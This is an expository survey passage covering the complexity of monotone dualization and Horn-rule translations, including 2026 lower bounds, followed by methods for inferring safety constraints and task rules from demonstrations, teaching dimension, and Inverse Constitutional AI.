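Algorithm B also handles rare elements efficiently. It counts an element as rare if it appears in at most 1/χ of a list, where χ^χ equals the volume. For a volume of 256, χ is 4, so the threshold is a quarter of the list. When an element is rare among the rules, B first solves the question in which the element is present. It then uses the answer to split the rest into one small question for each listed set that contains the element. The volume of each small question is at most the original volume times the element's share of the rules. This reduces the running time to N^O(log N / log log N), still the best known bound in general.

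Such a bound is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows with N, but very slowly. Eiter and colleagues also showed that if a list is incomplete, on the order of log² N bits are enough to describe a path through B's splits to a discrepancy. Someone who knew those bits could prove the omission in polynomial time.

### The 2026 lower bound

When Eiter, Makino and Gottlob surveyed the problem in *Computational Aspects of Monotone Dualization* (2006), the existence of a polynomial-time test had been an open question for more than 25 years. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, October 2026) proved that no such test exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

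The exponential time hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables and o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. 3SAT is the task of deciding whether a formula whose clauses have at most three conditions is satisfiable. The hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^√n but allows 1.4ⁿ. It implies that P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether their differing would imply the hypothesis.

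Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can test completeness in N^o(√(log N / log log N)) time, and the same limit applies to dualization when N includes the length of the output. A polynomial has a constant exponent, while this one grows without limit, so output-polynomial dualization is impossible. The table compares the growth of the exponents in the two bounds, leaving out constant factors:

| N | Fredman and Khachiyan's upper bound | Lower bound under the hypothesis |
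|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 100.3 | 10.0 |

The theorem concerns growth as N increases, so the table does not give minimum running times for lists of a particular size.

### From formulas to incomplete lists

The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a family of rules and a list of some of its minimal transversals. The list is incomplete exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast completeness test would also solve 3SAT quickly.

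The construction first divides the n variables into k blocks of at most b variables. Every possible assignment to a block becomes an element. For example, a block containing x₁ and x₂ has the elements 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each block has a rule that requires at least one of its elements, and each clause has a rule that requires at least one element that makes the clause true. If a second block contains x₃ and x₄, the clause "x₁ or x₃ or not x₄" becomes a rule with five elements: 10 and 11 from the first block, and 00, 10 and 11 from the second.

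Picking one element from every block assigns a value to every variable. Picking 01 from both blocks makes x₁ and x₃ false and x₄ true, so the clause is false, and neither element appears in the clause's rule. Such a selection satisfies all the rules exactly when the corresponding assignment satisfies the formula.

Other selections can satisfy the rules without describing an assignment. For example, a selection that contains both 01 and 10 from the first block makes x₁ both true and false. The list must include every minimal transversal of this kind, and there could be too many to write down.

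Kobayashi and colleagues keep these transversals short by *padding* the rules. They give each element a number for every rule and replace each rule with many longer copies. To make a copy, they choose one number for each block and add every element whose number for that rule differs from the one chosen for its block. If two elements of the same block have different numbers for a rule, every copy of that rule contains at least one of them, so together they satisfy all the copies.

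When a selection has only one element from each block, every rule has a copy that corresponds to choosing exactly those elements' numbers. The padding in that copy includes none of the selected elements, so the selection satisfies the copy only if it satisfies the original rule.

If every element in a block had its own number, any two elements would satisfy all the rules, but each rule would need at least 2ⁿ copies. Kobayashi and colleagues instead assign each element a polynomial of degree less than t over a finite field, a number system with finitely many values. The element's number for a rule is the polynomial's value at a point that belongs to that rule. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than t − 1 points, so two elements from a block satisfy every copy of all but at most t − 1 rules. Satisfying every copy of a remaining rule takes at most two more elements. A minimal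 transversal with two elements from the same block therefore has at most 2 + 2(t − 1) = 2t elements.

The construction has more than 2t blocks, so a transversal that describes an assignment has more than 2t elements. A program can try every set of up to 2t elements and list those that are minimal transversals. Any minimal transversal missing from this list has one element from each block and describes a satisfying assignment.

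A larger t produces more short transversals to list, while a smaller t produces more blocks and so more copies of each rule. These effects balance when t is roughly (n/log n)^(1/3), and the total length N is then 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)). For lists of this length, log N multiplied by √(log N / log log N) grows no faster than n. A test that ran in N^o(√(log N / log log N)) time would therefore solve 3SAT in 2^o(n) time, contradicting the hypothesis.

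OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and Kobayashi and colleagues then revised and verified it. They would like to replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the weaker assumption that P and NP differ, but the usual method, proving that the problem is coNP-complete, probably won't work. A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm solves this problem in quasi-polynomial time, so if the problem were coNP-complete, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

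The result also leaves many restricted cases tractable. Output-polynomial algorithms exist if no rule has more than a fixed number r of members. If no element appears in more than a fixed number of rules, dualization is possible with polynomial delay. *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (2026) extends the reduction to short rules. It proves that, under the strong version of the hypothesis, polynomial delay is impossible for every fixed r of at least 4, although incremental polynomial time is possible. A user whose rules each name at most four options can therefore get a complete list, but perhaps with increasingly long waits between entries.

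### Limits of particular algorithms

Implementations of Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms run much faster than the upper bounds suggest, so the bounds might have been too high. In *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, Elbassioni (2026) proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that both algorithms still take more than polynomial time on some inputs.

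For algorithm A, the difficult inputs come from a specification that grows in levels. It starts with "include 1 or 2". The next level takes four copies with separate elements and requires either both of the first two copies or both of the last two. Repeating this gives the specifications below. The last column shows how many calls A must make that do not split any further, calculated with Elbassioni's method:

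| Elements | Rules | Minimal transversals | Final calls of algorithm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 | at least 4 |
| 32 | 64 | 128 | at least 1,936 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 32,768 | more than 112 trillion |

The method expresses the specification as a polynomial that equals 1 for permitted selections and 0 for all others. A's splits divide this polynomial into terms, each a product of factors x or 1 − x, and every final call produces at most two terms. Elbassioni substitutes the complex number z = (1 + i√3)/2 for every variable. Both z and 1 − z have absolute value 1, so each term does too. The number of terms is therefore at least the absolute value of the whole polynomial. For "include 1 or 2", the polynomial is 2z − z², with absolute value √3. Each further level raises this absolute value to roughly the fourth power.

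Algorithm A makes N^Ω(log N) calls on this family, where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. For algorithm B, Elbassioni uses the padded rules of Kobayashi and colleagues without deriving them from a formula. B has to split this family into many smaller copies of itself, so it makes N^Ω(√(log N / log log N)) calls.

Both bounds hold no matter which of the allowed elements the algorithms split on. But they apply only to the original procedures, which re-solve a repeated subproblem each time it appears. A program that stores earlier answers or divides the problem differently might avoid them. The result of Kobayashi and colleagues covers every algorithm, but it depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

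The padded family is also hard for Berge multiplication, which adds the rules one at a time and updates the full list of minimal transversals after each. The intermediate lists can be much longer than the final one, as in the double description method for polytopes. Elbassioni shows that this happens on the padded family regardless of the order in which the rules are added.

Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search (MMCS) is usually the fastest program in practice. It builds a selection by repeatedly taking an unsatisfied rule and trying each of that rule's available members. It abandons a selection when some member no longer has a rule that it alone satisfies, because no minimal transversal can contain such a selection.

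MMCS picks the rule with the fewest available members, which can greatly shorten the search. Suppose one rule requires w, and each of thirty others requires w or one of two elements that appear in no other rule. The only minimal transversal is {w}, which MMCS finds immediately. Hörmann and Schirneck prove that MMCS would explore at least 2³⁰ selections, more than a billion, if it avoided the shortest rule. They also construct inputs that have only polynomially many minimal transversals but take exponential time with the usual settings. Trying the members in a better order solves those inputs quickly, but a modified construction makes that order slow too.

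### Consequences for Horn rules

Khardon proved that, for Horn rules, testing whether a list of characteristic models is complete is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to computing the characteristic models from the rules and to computing rules from the characteristic models. If any one of these three tasks has an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of its input and output, all three do.

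The main step is to turn a yes/no test into a method for finding a missing exemplar. Take the five Horn rules from the previous section, whose characteristic models are 1110, 0101 and 1000, and suppose the list lacks 0101. The test reports that the list is incomplete. We then try to set each variable to 1 in turn, keeping only the exemplars that have a 1 there:

1. With a = 1, the rules permit only 1110 and 1000, and both are on the list. The missing exemplar must have a = 0.
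2. With b = 1, the list has only 1110, but the rules also permit 0100 and 0101. Something is missing, so we keep b = 1.
3. With b = 1 and c = 1, the rules permit only 1110, so the missing exemplar has c = 0.
4. With b = 1 and d = 1, the rules permit 0101 and the list has nothing, so we keep d = 1.

The result is 0101. The method sets variables only to 1 because we can then discard every exemplar with a 0 there, as in the intersection test. A 0 requires only one exemplar with a 0 there, so we could not discard the others.

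Repeating this produces all the characteristic models from the rules. To get rules from exemplars, Khardon uses the learning method of Angluin, Frazier and Pitt described in the previous section. The completeness test gives a counterexample whenever the proposed rules permit too much.

Khardon also proved that computing the characteristic models is at least as hard as dualization, and Kavvadias, Papadimitriou and Sideri had proved the same for the opposite translation. For Khardon's result, let 1 mean that a technician is absent. "Include at least one of 1 and 2" becomes "1 and 2 may not both be absent", which is a Horn clause. The three staffing rules then have the characteristic models 100, 010 and 001, and the technicians present in each form the minimal transversals {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2}. Other specifications may have more characteristic models than minimal transversals, but at most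 n + 1 times as many, by Khardon and Roth's limit. A program can therefore compute them all and keep the maximal ones without taking much longer.

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, neither Horn translation has an output-polynomial algorithm. This follows from the October 2026 result, because such an algorithm for either translation would also give an output-polynomial algorithm for dualization.

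*Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) had already shown a stronger result in July. The Horn completeness test is coNP-complete, so the translations have no output-polynomial algorithms unless P = NP. This holds even if every listed exemplar is correct and necessary and no rule has more than three conditions in its "if" part. The main proof is by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro.

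Babin's proof represents each variable of a formula by two choices, true and false. If a selection includes at least one choice for every variable and makes some clause false, the Horn rules force it to include a further element x. The exemplar list includes characteristic models that leave out x and both choices for some variable. A satisfying assignment gives another permitted case that leaves out x but includes a choice for every variable, so the list is missing an exemplar. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the list is complete.

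Dualization has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, but a quasi-polynomial test for Horn exemplar lists would solve 3SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, testing a Horn exemplar list is strictly harder in general than testing a list of minimal transversals.

The gap disappears if the Horn rule list includes every rule that follows from the specification and has no unnecessary conditions. Khardon proved that translating in either direction is then equivalent to dualization, so Fredman and Khachiyan's method applies. However, this fuller list can be extremely long. Suppose twenty machines must not all run at once, and each has an attachment that may run only if its machine does. This specification can be written as 21 rules or as 400 characteristic models. But in the rule against running all twenty machines, we can replace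 any number of machines with their attachments and get another rule that follows, so the fuller list has more than a million rules.

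## Constraints and task rules inferred from demonstrations

The exemplar lists in the earlier sections came with a closure rule. A *demonstration*, a recorded instance of behavior that someone takes as permitted or desired, usually comes without one. Suppose the operators of a delivery robot always steer it around the loading dock. The dock may be off limits, or the operators may never have had a reason to go there. More recordings of the same kind cannot settle the question, because a recording can only prove that a proposed rule is too strict. Every recording satisfies the true rules, so it also satisfies any looser rules, including an empty rule list that permits everything.

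Any method that infers rules from demonstrations therefore needs a bias, an assumption that favors some of the rule lists consistent with the demonstrations over others. Averaging and intersection are such biases, because each selects the tightest rule list of a particular form. Training language models on demonstrations involves the same ambiguity, but with formal rules, researchers can work out the exact assumption behind each bias.

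### Permitting only averages of the demonstrations

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints from demonstrators whose goals are unknown. Drivers at an intersection, for example, have different destinations and preferences but share the same safety rules. The method summarizes each driver's *policy*, or way of choosing an action in every situation, by the average values of a few features, such as how often the car exceeds the speed limit. Each unknown constraint limits a weighted sum of these averages.

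The method permits a policy only if its feature values are a weighted average of the demonstrators' values. The demonstrations are thus an exemplar list interpreted using the averaging rule, and the permitted region is a polytope called the *convex hull* of the demonstrations.

Every policy in the hull is safe. If two drivers speed 10 percent and 18 percent of the time, and both are within the unknown limit, any average of the two is also within it. The same argument works for any weighted sum of features. The drivers do not need to be skilled or efficient, as long as they obey the constraints. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger region can be assumed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints permits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

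However, the hull can forbid a lot of harmless behavior. Suppose drivers may speed and may follow too closely at most 20 percent of the time each. One driver does neither, one only speeds, 20 percent of the time, and one only follows too closely, also 20 percent of the time. Their hull is a triangle in which the two percentages add up to at most 20. A policy that does each 15 percent of the time satisfies the true rules but is outside the triangle. The method also has no information about which direction is safer, so if every driver speeds between 5 and 20 percent of the time, the hull excludes a policy that never speeds.

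The guarantee holds only if every demonstrator obeys the constraints and the features include everything the constraints depend on. If noise is limited but no feature measures it, a policy in the hull may be too loud. The method also has to estimate the average feature values from recordings, but with enough recordings of each driver, any resulting violation is probably small. A more cautious version of the hull allows for the estimation error, but it can be empty when the estimates are poor.

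### Why a learned reward is not enough

A common alternative is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behavior optimal. Lindner and colleagues give a simple example in which this must fail. Suppose a machine has two pumps, and each may do at most half of the work, so the only permitted policy is an even split. Any reward that makes an even split optimal has to value both pumps equally, so using only the first pump is also optimal, even though it breaks a constraint.

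Adding a shared penalty to known rewards doesn't solve the problem either. If one task rewards the use of either pump equally, the penalty must be the same for both pumps. But if another task gives a higher reward for using the second pump, the penalty must cancel that difference, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

### How many rules the hull produces

Lindner and colleagues turn the hull into linear constraints by facet enumeration, so that standard planning algorithms can use it. The inferred list may be far longer than the true one. Their driving simulation has four true constraints and nine features. The second column of the table below applies McMullen's formula, from the section on numeric limits, to 200 demonstrations:

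| Features | Most rules that 200 demonstrations can produce | Demonstrations that are enough for convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 349 |
| 4 | 19,700 | 1,843 |
| 9 | 116,819,040 | 94,553 |

The third column uses a convergence theorem by Lindner and colleagues, which assumes that each demonstrator is optimal for some reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The best policy for such a reward is at a corner of the true safe region, so the method needs demonstrations at the corners that matter. The table assumes that this region is a cube, with 2ᵈ corners for d features. After the listed number of demonstrations, the best policy in the hull has at most a 5 percent chance of being worse on a new task than the best safe policy. This bound holds if new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks.

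Both columns show worst cases. In the driving experiment, the method needed only about 200 demonstrations to find policies with high returns. But it inferred constraints using only the four features that appear in the true constraints, which gave it part of the answer in advance. Lindner and colleagues made this choice for simplicity and note that using all nine features would take more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

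They keep the list shorter by building the hull gradually. At each step they add the demonstration farthest from the current hull, stopping when all the remaining demonstrations are close to it. Leaving out demonstrations can only shrink the hull, so the result is still safe. When planning is itself a linear program, another option would be to use weights on the demonstrations as auxiliary variables and skip the conversion.

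### Grid and driving experiments

The first experiments used grids of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goal cells and four constraints on how often an agent could visit 10 "limited" cells. Over 100 random seeds, the hull method consistently returned safe policies, which approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning produced safe policies, although one was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

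Another baseline stored the demonstrated policies and chose the best one for each new task. It did as well as the hull method until the environment changed. During training, the agent took a random action instead of the intended one 20 percent of the time, but in the test it always took the action it intended. The stored policies then visited the limited cells at different rates and broke the constraints. The hull's constraints remained valid because they apply to the visit rates themselves.

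In the driving simulation, a car had to cross a four-way intersection. The true constraints allowed it to speed in up to 20 percent of steps, follow too closely in 20 percent, leave the road in 10 percent and collide in 5 percent, so "safe" is a much weaker standard here than on a real road. Constraints learned only from left and right turns also kept the car safe when it had to go straight, and constraints learned among defensive drivers still worked among aggressive ones. With inverse reinforcement learning, the car usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward.

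The hull method was safe partly because the car sometimes didn't drive. When the hull was small, the planner sometimes found no policy inside it, so the car stood still before the intersection and earned no reward. Every policy the planner did find in the hull was safe.

### Adding as few rules as possible

If demonstrators are both safe and optimal, their behavior is evidence about what is forbidden. Suppose a driver's reward increases with speeding, but the driver speeds only 20 percent of the time. Speeding 25 percent of the time would have earned more reward, so it must have been forbidden or impossible.

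Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of evidence. They assume that the reward R is known and that demonstrators tend to choose trajectories with high rewards. For a set of constraints C, the probability of N independent demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N is

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | C) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

if they all satisfy C, and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over every trajectory ξ that C permits. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the most likely constraints are those that make Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding any demonstration. This means forbidding the trajectories that an unconstrained agent would have been most likely to take.

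For example, suppose a person crosses a room of three by three cells, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side. The reward is minus the number of steps. Without diagonal moves or repeated cells, there are seven routes of at most four steps. The direct route through the center takes two steps, and the other six take four. Three people are recorded, and all of them walk along the top edge. The table shows how likely one person is to take this route under different rules:

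| Forbidden cell | Routes left | Probability of the top route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7.5% |
| Bottom left, or bottom right | 5 | 8.8% |
| Bottom middle | 4 | 9.6% |
| Center | 2 | 50% |

Forbidding the center makes the three recordings together about 300 times as likely. Forbidding a bottom cell raises their likelihood much less, because few people would have gone there anyway.

Likelihood alone does not favor a short rule list. Forbidding everything that nobody had done would give the top route a probability of 100 percent, and Scobee and Sastry point out that this is always the best solution when the possible constraints are unlimited. They therefore keep the list short by restricting the candidates and setting a stopping threshold. They consider only constraints that forbid a single state, action or feature. The algorithm repeatedly adds the one that removes the most probability,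 and it stops when another would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behavior.

Three recordings are too few for this to work reliably. In the example, forbidding a bottom cell as well as the center would raise the probability of the top route from 50 to 100 percent. The algorithm would measure this as an improvement of 0.69 and add the rule, because Scobee and Sastry's threshold was 0.1. But if people chose between top and bottom by tossing a coin, there would be a one in eight chance that all three took the top route. If one of them had taken the bottom route, the algorithm would have forbidden only the center.

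In their own tests, the algorithm similarly inferred more false constraints when there were fewer demonstrations or the threshold was lower. With 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid, it correctly found constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but agents would hardly ever have made that move anyway because the task was to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also forbade three cells outside it.

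The hull method forbids any behavior the demonstrations have not shown to be safe, while Scobee and Sastry's method permits such behavior unless its absence from them is surprising. With too few demonstrations, the hull method is likely to be too strict, and Scobee and Sastry's may be too loose, as with the missed diagonal. The hull method seems better for safety limits, particularly because it does not require a known reward, but it may be impractical if demonstrations are scarce or there are many features.

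### Forbidden regions that demonstrations can reveal

Even perfect demonstrations with known rewards leave some rules undetermined. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) studied demonstrators who complete each task optimally within the rules, for example by taking the shortest permitted path. In that example, any shorter path that obeys the known rules must break an unknown one, so at least one point on it is forbidden.

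In a grid, each path that scores better than the demonstrated one gives a requirement of the form "at least one of these cells is forbidden", like the staffing rules in the previous section. The smallest sets of forbidden cells that explain the demonstrations are therefore minimal transversals, and listing all of them is a dualization problem. Chou and colleagues find the cells that are certainly forbidden without the full list, by checking separately for each cell whether any explanation leaves it permitted. Without further assumptions about the shape of the forbidden region, a cell is certainly forbidden only when it is the only cell in doubt on some better-scoring path.

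They tested this on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. There are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible sets of forbidden cells. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated paths | Also using cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations visit 17 cells. Without any assumption about costs, each of the other eight could be permitted or forbidden, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, including that nothing is forbidden. If we assume the demonstrator would have taken a lower-cost path had one been permitted, only two cells remain uncertain, and at least one of them must be forbidden. Further demonstrations could not resolve this uncertainty, because no task has a lower-cost path that passes through just one of the two.

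For movement in general, Chou and colleagues proved that demonstrations can identify only the outer shell of a forbidden region. To show that a point is forbidden, we need a path that is more efficient than the demonstrated one and whose other points are all permitted. That path enters the region in one step and leaves it in the next, so the forbidden point cannot be deeper than one step. If movement is continuous, only the boundary can be identified. A courtyard with no gate would look the same as a solid building. This makes little difference to a robot that moves like the demonstrator, but it would matter to a drone that could land in the courtyard.

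Parts of the shell can remain unknown too. If the cost is path length, a long straight wall is hard to detect because no shorter path has just one point behind it. Human demonstrators add uncertainty because they rarely find the lowest-cost path. When people steered a simulated car in one test, Chou and colleagues treated an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 percent of the demonstration's.

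### Recent work on what the learned constraint means

Later methods work in larger environments but still depend on strong assumptions. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. A robot may avoid the left side of a room because that side is forbidden or because there is nothing to gain there. Researchers therefore generally assume that the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior.

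The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes environments where the robot can earn more reward by breaking the constraint. In one, a pendulum receives more reward on the left but must not move too far left. The benchmark measures how often the learned policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so. A method can score well on both measures without recovering the true constraint, as long as its errors don't affect the policy.

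This approach, generally called *inverse constraint learning*, may also recover a rule other than the one the demonstrators had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows in theory and in experiments that it recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, instead of only the failures themselves. Suppose the only rule is not to hit a wall. Careful drivers also never travel at 100 kilometers per hour five meters from the wall, because they could not stop in time, so a method that learns from them will forbid this too. The learned rule is right for cars with their brakes, but it would be too strict for a car that stops faster and too loose for a heavy truck.

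Assuming a known reward is still common. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations from several tasks, each with its own known reward. Its method alternates between training a policy to maximize the reward under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, so that states visited only by the policy become forbidden.

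Another way to reduce ambiguity is to choose the tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that earlier methods used whatever demonstrations they were given, including uninformative ones. Its algorithm chooses start and goal states so that the next demonstration should reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the loading dock example, it might choose a delivery whose shortest route crosses the dock. If the operator took a detour, that would be good evidence that the dock is off limits. Researchers are still looking for ways to learn constraints without unsafe examples. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does this for collision constraints on a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

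### Rules about order in time

Some rules concern the order of events, so they cannot be expressed as a list of forbidden places. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, consider a robot that must reach a charger without touching lava. If it gets wet, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges, so whether it may enter the charger depends on where it has been.

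The robot already has the rule about lava and the charger and must learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. The method scores each candidate rule by comparing how often the demonstrations satisfy it with how often random actions would. If all n demonstrations satisfy a rule and random actions satisfy it with probability p, the score is proportional to (1/p)ⁿ. With five demonstrations, a rule that random actions satisfy half the time scores 32, and a rule that random actions satisfy a tenth of the time scores 100,000. A rule that permits everything scores 1. The method therefore favors the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations, much as the hull does.

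The candidates came from a small grammar that combines four tile colors with logical connectives and expressions such as "always", "at least once" and "since". It gives 930 rules, excluding those that can never hold. Calculating p is the slow part, so the algorithm first works out which rules imply others. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the looser one. It calculated p for 172 of the 930 candidates and found the correct drying rule in about 95 seconds, roughly 5.5 times faster than checking them all.

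Five demonstrations are enough mainly because of the grammar. Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each in one of four directions. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and a specification could permit any subset of them. Without a grammar, identifying the right subset would take 1,048,576 yes/no questions in the worst case. The scoring method would also fail, because it would give the highest score to the rule that permits only the five demonstrations. The researchers chose a grammar that excludes that rule and includes the correct one.

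Even with 930 candidates, identifying one through yes/no questions takes at least ten questions in the worst case, because nine have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. Five demonstrations can be enough because a whole path contains more information than one yes/no answer. The 172 queries are calculations by the computer, not questions to a teacher, so they aren't comparable with either number.

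Once the robot has learned the drying rule, it can combine that rule with the one about lava and the charger, and any behavior that satisfies the combined list satisfies both rules. Rewards are harder to combine and can fail after small changes to the environment. In one example, a learned reward led the robot safely to a charger, but removing one charging tile made a path through lava optimal under the same reward.

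*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed grammar with finite automata. Such an automaton reads the colors along a path one at a time, tracks which of a few states it is in, and accepts or rejects the path at the end. There are infinitely many of these automata, so the algorithm cannot check them all.

The algorithm starts with a guess about the task and looks for behavior that would be surprising if the guess were right. Suppose the guess is only "reach the charger and avoid lava", but in the demonstration the robot slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. A robot with that task would probably have gone straight to the charger. The algorithm therefore labels the direct path a failure, searches for small automata that agree with all the labels so far, and tries again with one of them as its new guess.

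When the algorithm was given the rule about lava and the charger in advance, it needed a single incomplete demonstration and fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. Without that rule, it used two complete demonstrations. In both cases the best automaton included the drying rule. However, the automata differed from the true task in places where the demonstrations fit more than one possibility. If a task forbids some kind of tile but the grid contains none, no demonstration on that grid can reveal the rule.

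A preference for short descriptions largely replaces the grammar as the way to limit the candidates. Fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ automata have descriptions of at most b bits, so favoring short ones is similar to using a small set of candidates. The researchers also removed blank tiles from the paths and merged repeated colors, which steers the search away from rules that count steps. A rule such as "spend at least three steps on the drying tile" would be hard to learn this way.

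A newer method, *ILCL* (2025), learns logical constraints on the order of events and was tested in new, randomly generated environments. All the methods compared received the same features related to the true constraints, so, as in the driving experiment, the researchers had already decided which features could matter.

### Teaching dimension

The *teaching dimension* of a class of rules measures how many examples are needed to identify a rule in the class when a teacher who knows the rule chooses them. Each example is a case labeled "permitted" or "forbidden". A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

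*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) discusses a class in which each rule permits at most one case. With 929 cases, this class has 930 rules, the same number as the robot has candidates. To teach a rule that permits one case, a teacher only has to label that case as permitted. To teach the rule that permits nothing, the teacher has to label all 929 cases as forbidden, so the teaching dimension is 929. So the size of a class does not determine how many examples a teacher needs.

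Some rules cannot be taught from permitted examples alone. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) defines a *positive teaching dimension* for teachers who may show only permitted examples. If the class includes a rule that permits everything, that rule fits every set of permitted examples, so no stricter rule has a positive teaching set, as in the loading dock problem.

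Forbidden examples can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to teach a rule. The ventilation unit from the first section permits temperatures from 18 to 24 and fan speeds from 1 to 5. If the learner knows that the permitted region is a rectangle with whole-number limits, six examples are enough to teach it. The permitted combinations (18, 1) and (24, 5) establish the rectangle's minimum size, and the forbidden combinations (17, 3), (25, 3), (21, 0) and (21, 6) rule out anything larger. With thirty settings instead of two, a teacher needs two permitted and 60 forbidden examples, while the exemplar list under the averaging rule needs more than a billion.

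These numbers assume a learner that considers every rule possible until an example excludes it. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that modern machine learning systems usually settle on one rule instead, so the classic definition doesn't describe them well. A learner that always picks the smallest rectangle, or its equivalent for thirty settings, needs only two permitted examples at opposite corners and no forbidden ones. But if the true limits don't form a rectangle, such a learner may permit unsafe settings.

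## Preference examples summarised as written principles, and principles turned back into labels

Developers of language models also collect another kind of example by showing a person two replies to the same request and recording which one the person prefers. They use these pairwise choices to train and rank models. A choice is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because the preferred reply may still be poor and the other may be acceptable. It also comes without a reason. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that two options usually differ in many ways, any of which could explain the choice. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes, but a statistical model that treats all differences alike might attribute the choice to Brown's earlier place in the alphabet.

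One remedy is to summarise the choices as a short, readable list of principles. A model can then use the principles to label pairs of replies, and researchers can check how often its labels match the original choices. The theorems about polytopes and Horn clauses do not cover principles written in English, so researchers have to measure how much such a list loses.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treated the task as a form of compression. They call a list of principles a *constitution*, and look for the constitution c that solves

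maximize agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p₀ is the set of original choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when its prompt contains the constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and n is the largest number of principles allowed. Because agreement depends on M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

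Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model one pair at a time, with the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it.
2. Cluster the principles by similarity of meaning.
3. Keep one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. Ask a model which reply each remaining principle favors in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there.
5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10 percent of the pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top n.

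Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial choices that followed three known rules, with ten pairs for each rule. In one set, the rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The algorithm often recovered principles close to the original rules.

When principles are extracted from human choices, there is no known list to check them against. Several constitutions may fit the choices equally well, and a principle can fit even if nobody followed it. For example, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" reply applied to 97.1 percent of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and matched the user's choice in 57.1 percent of those. Few users would say they want overly long replies, but long replies may tend to contain other things they like. A developer would still want to know about the pattern, since a model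 trained on these choices could learn to be long-winded.

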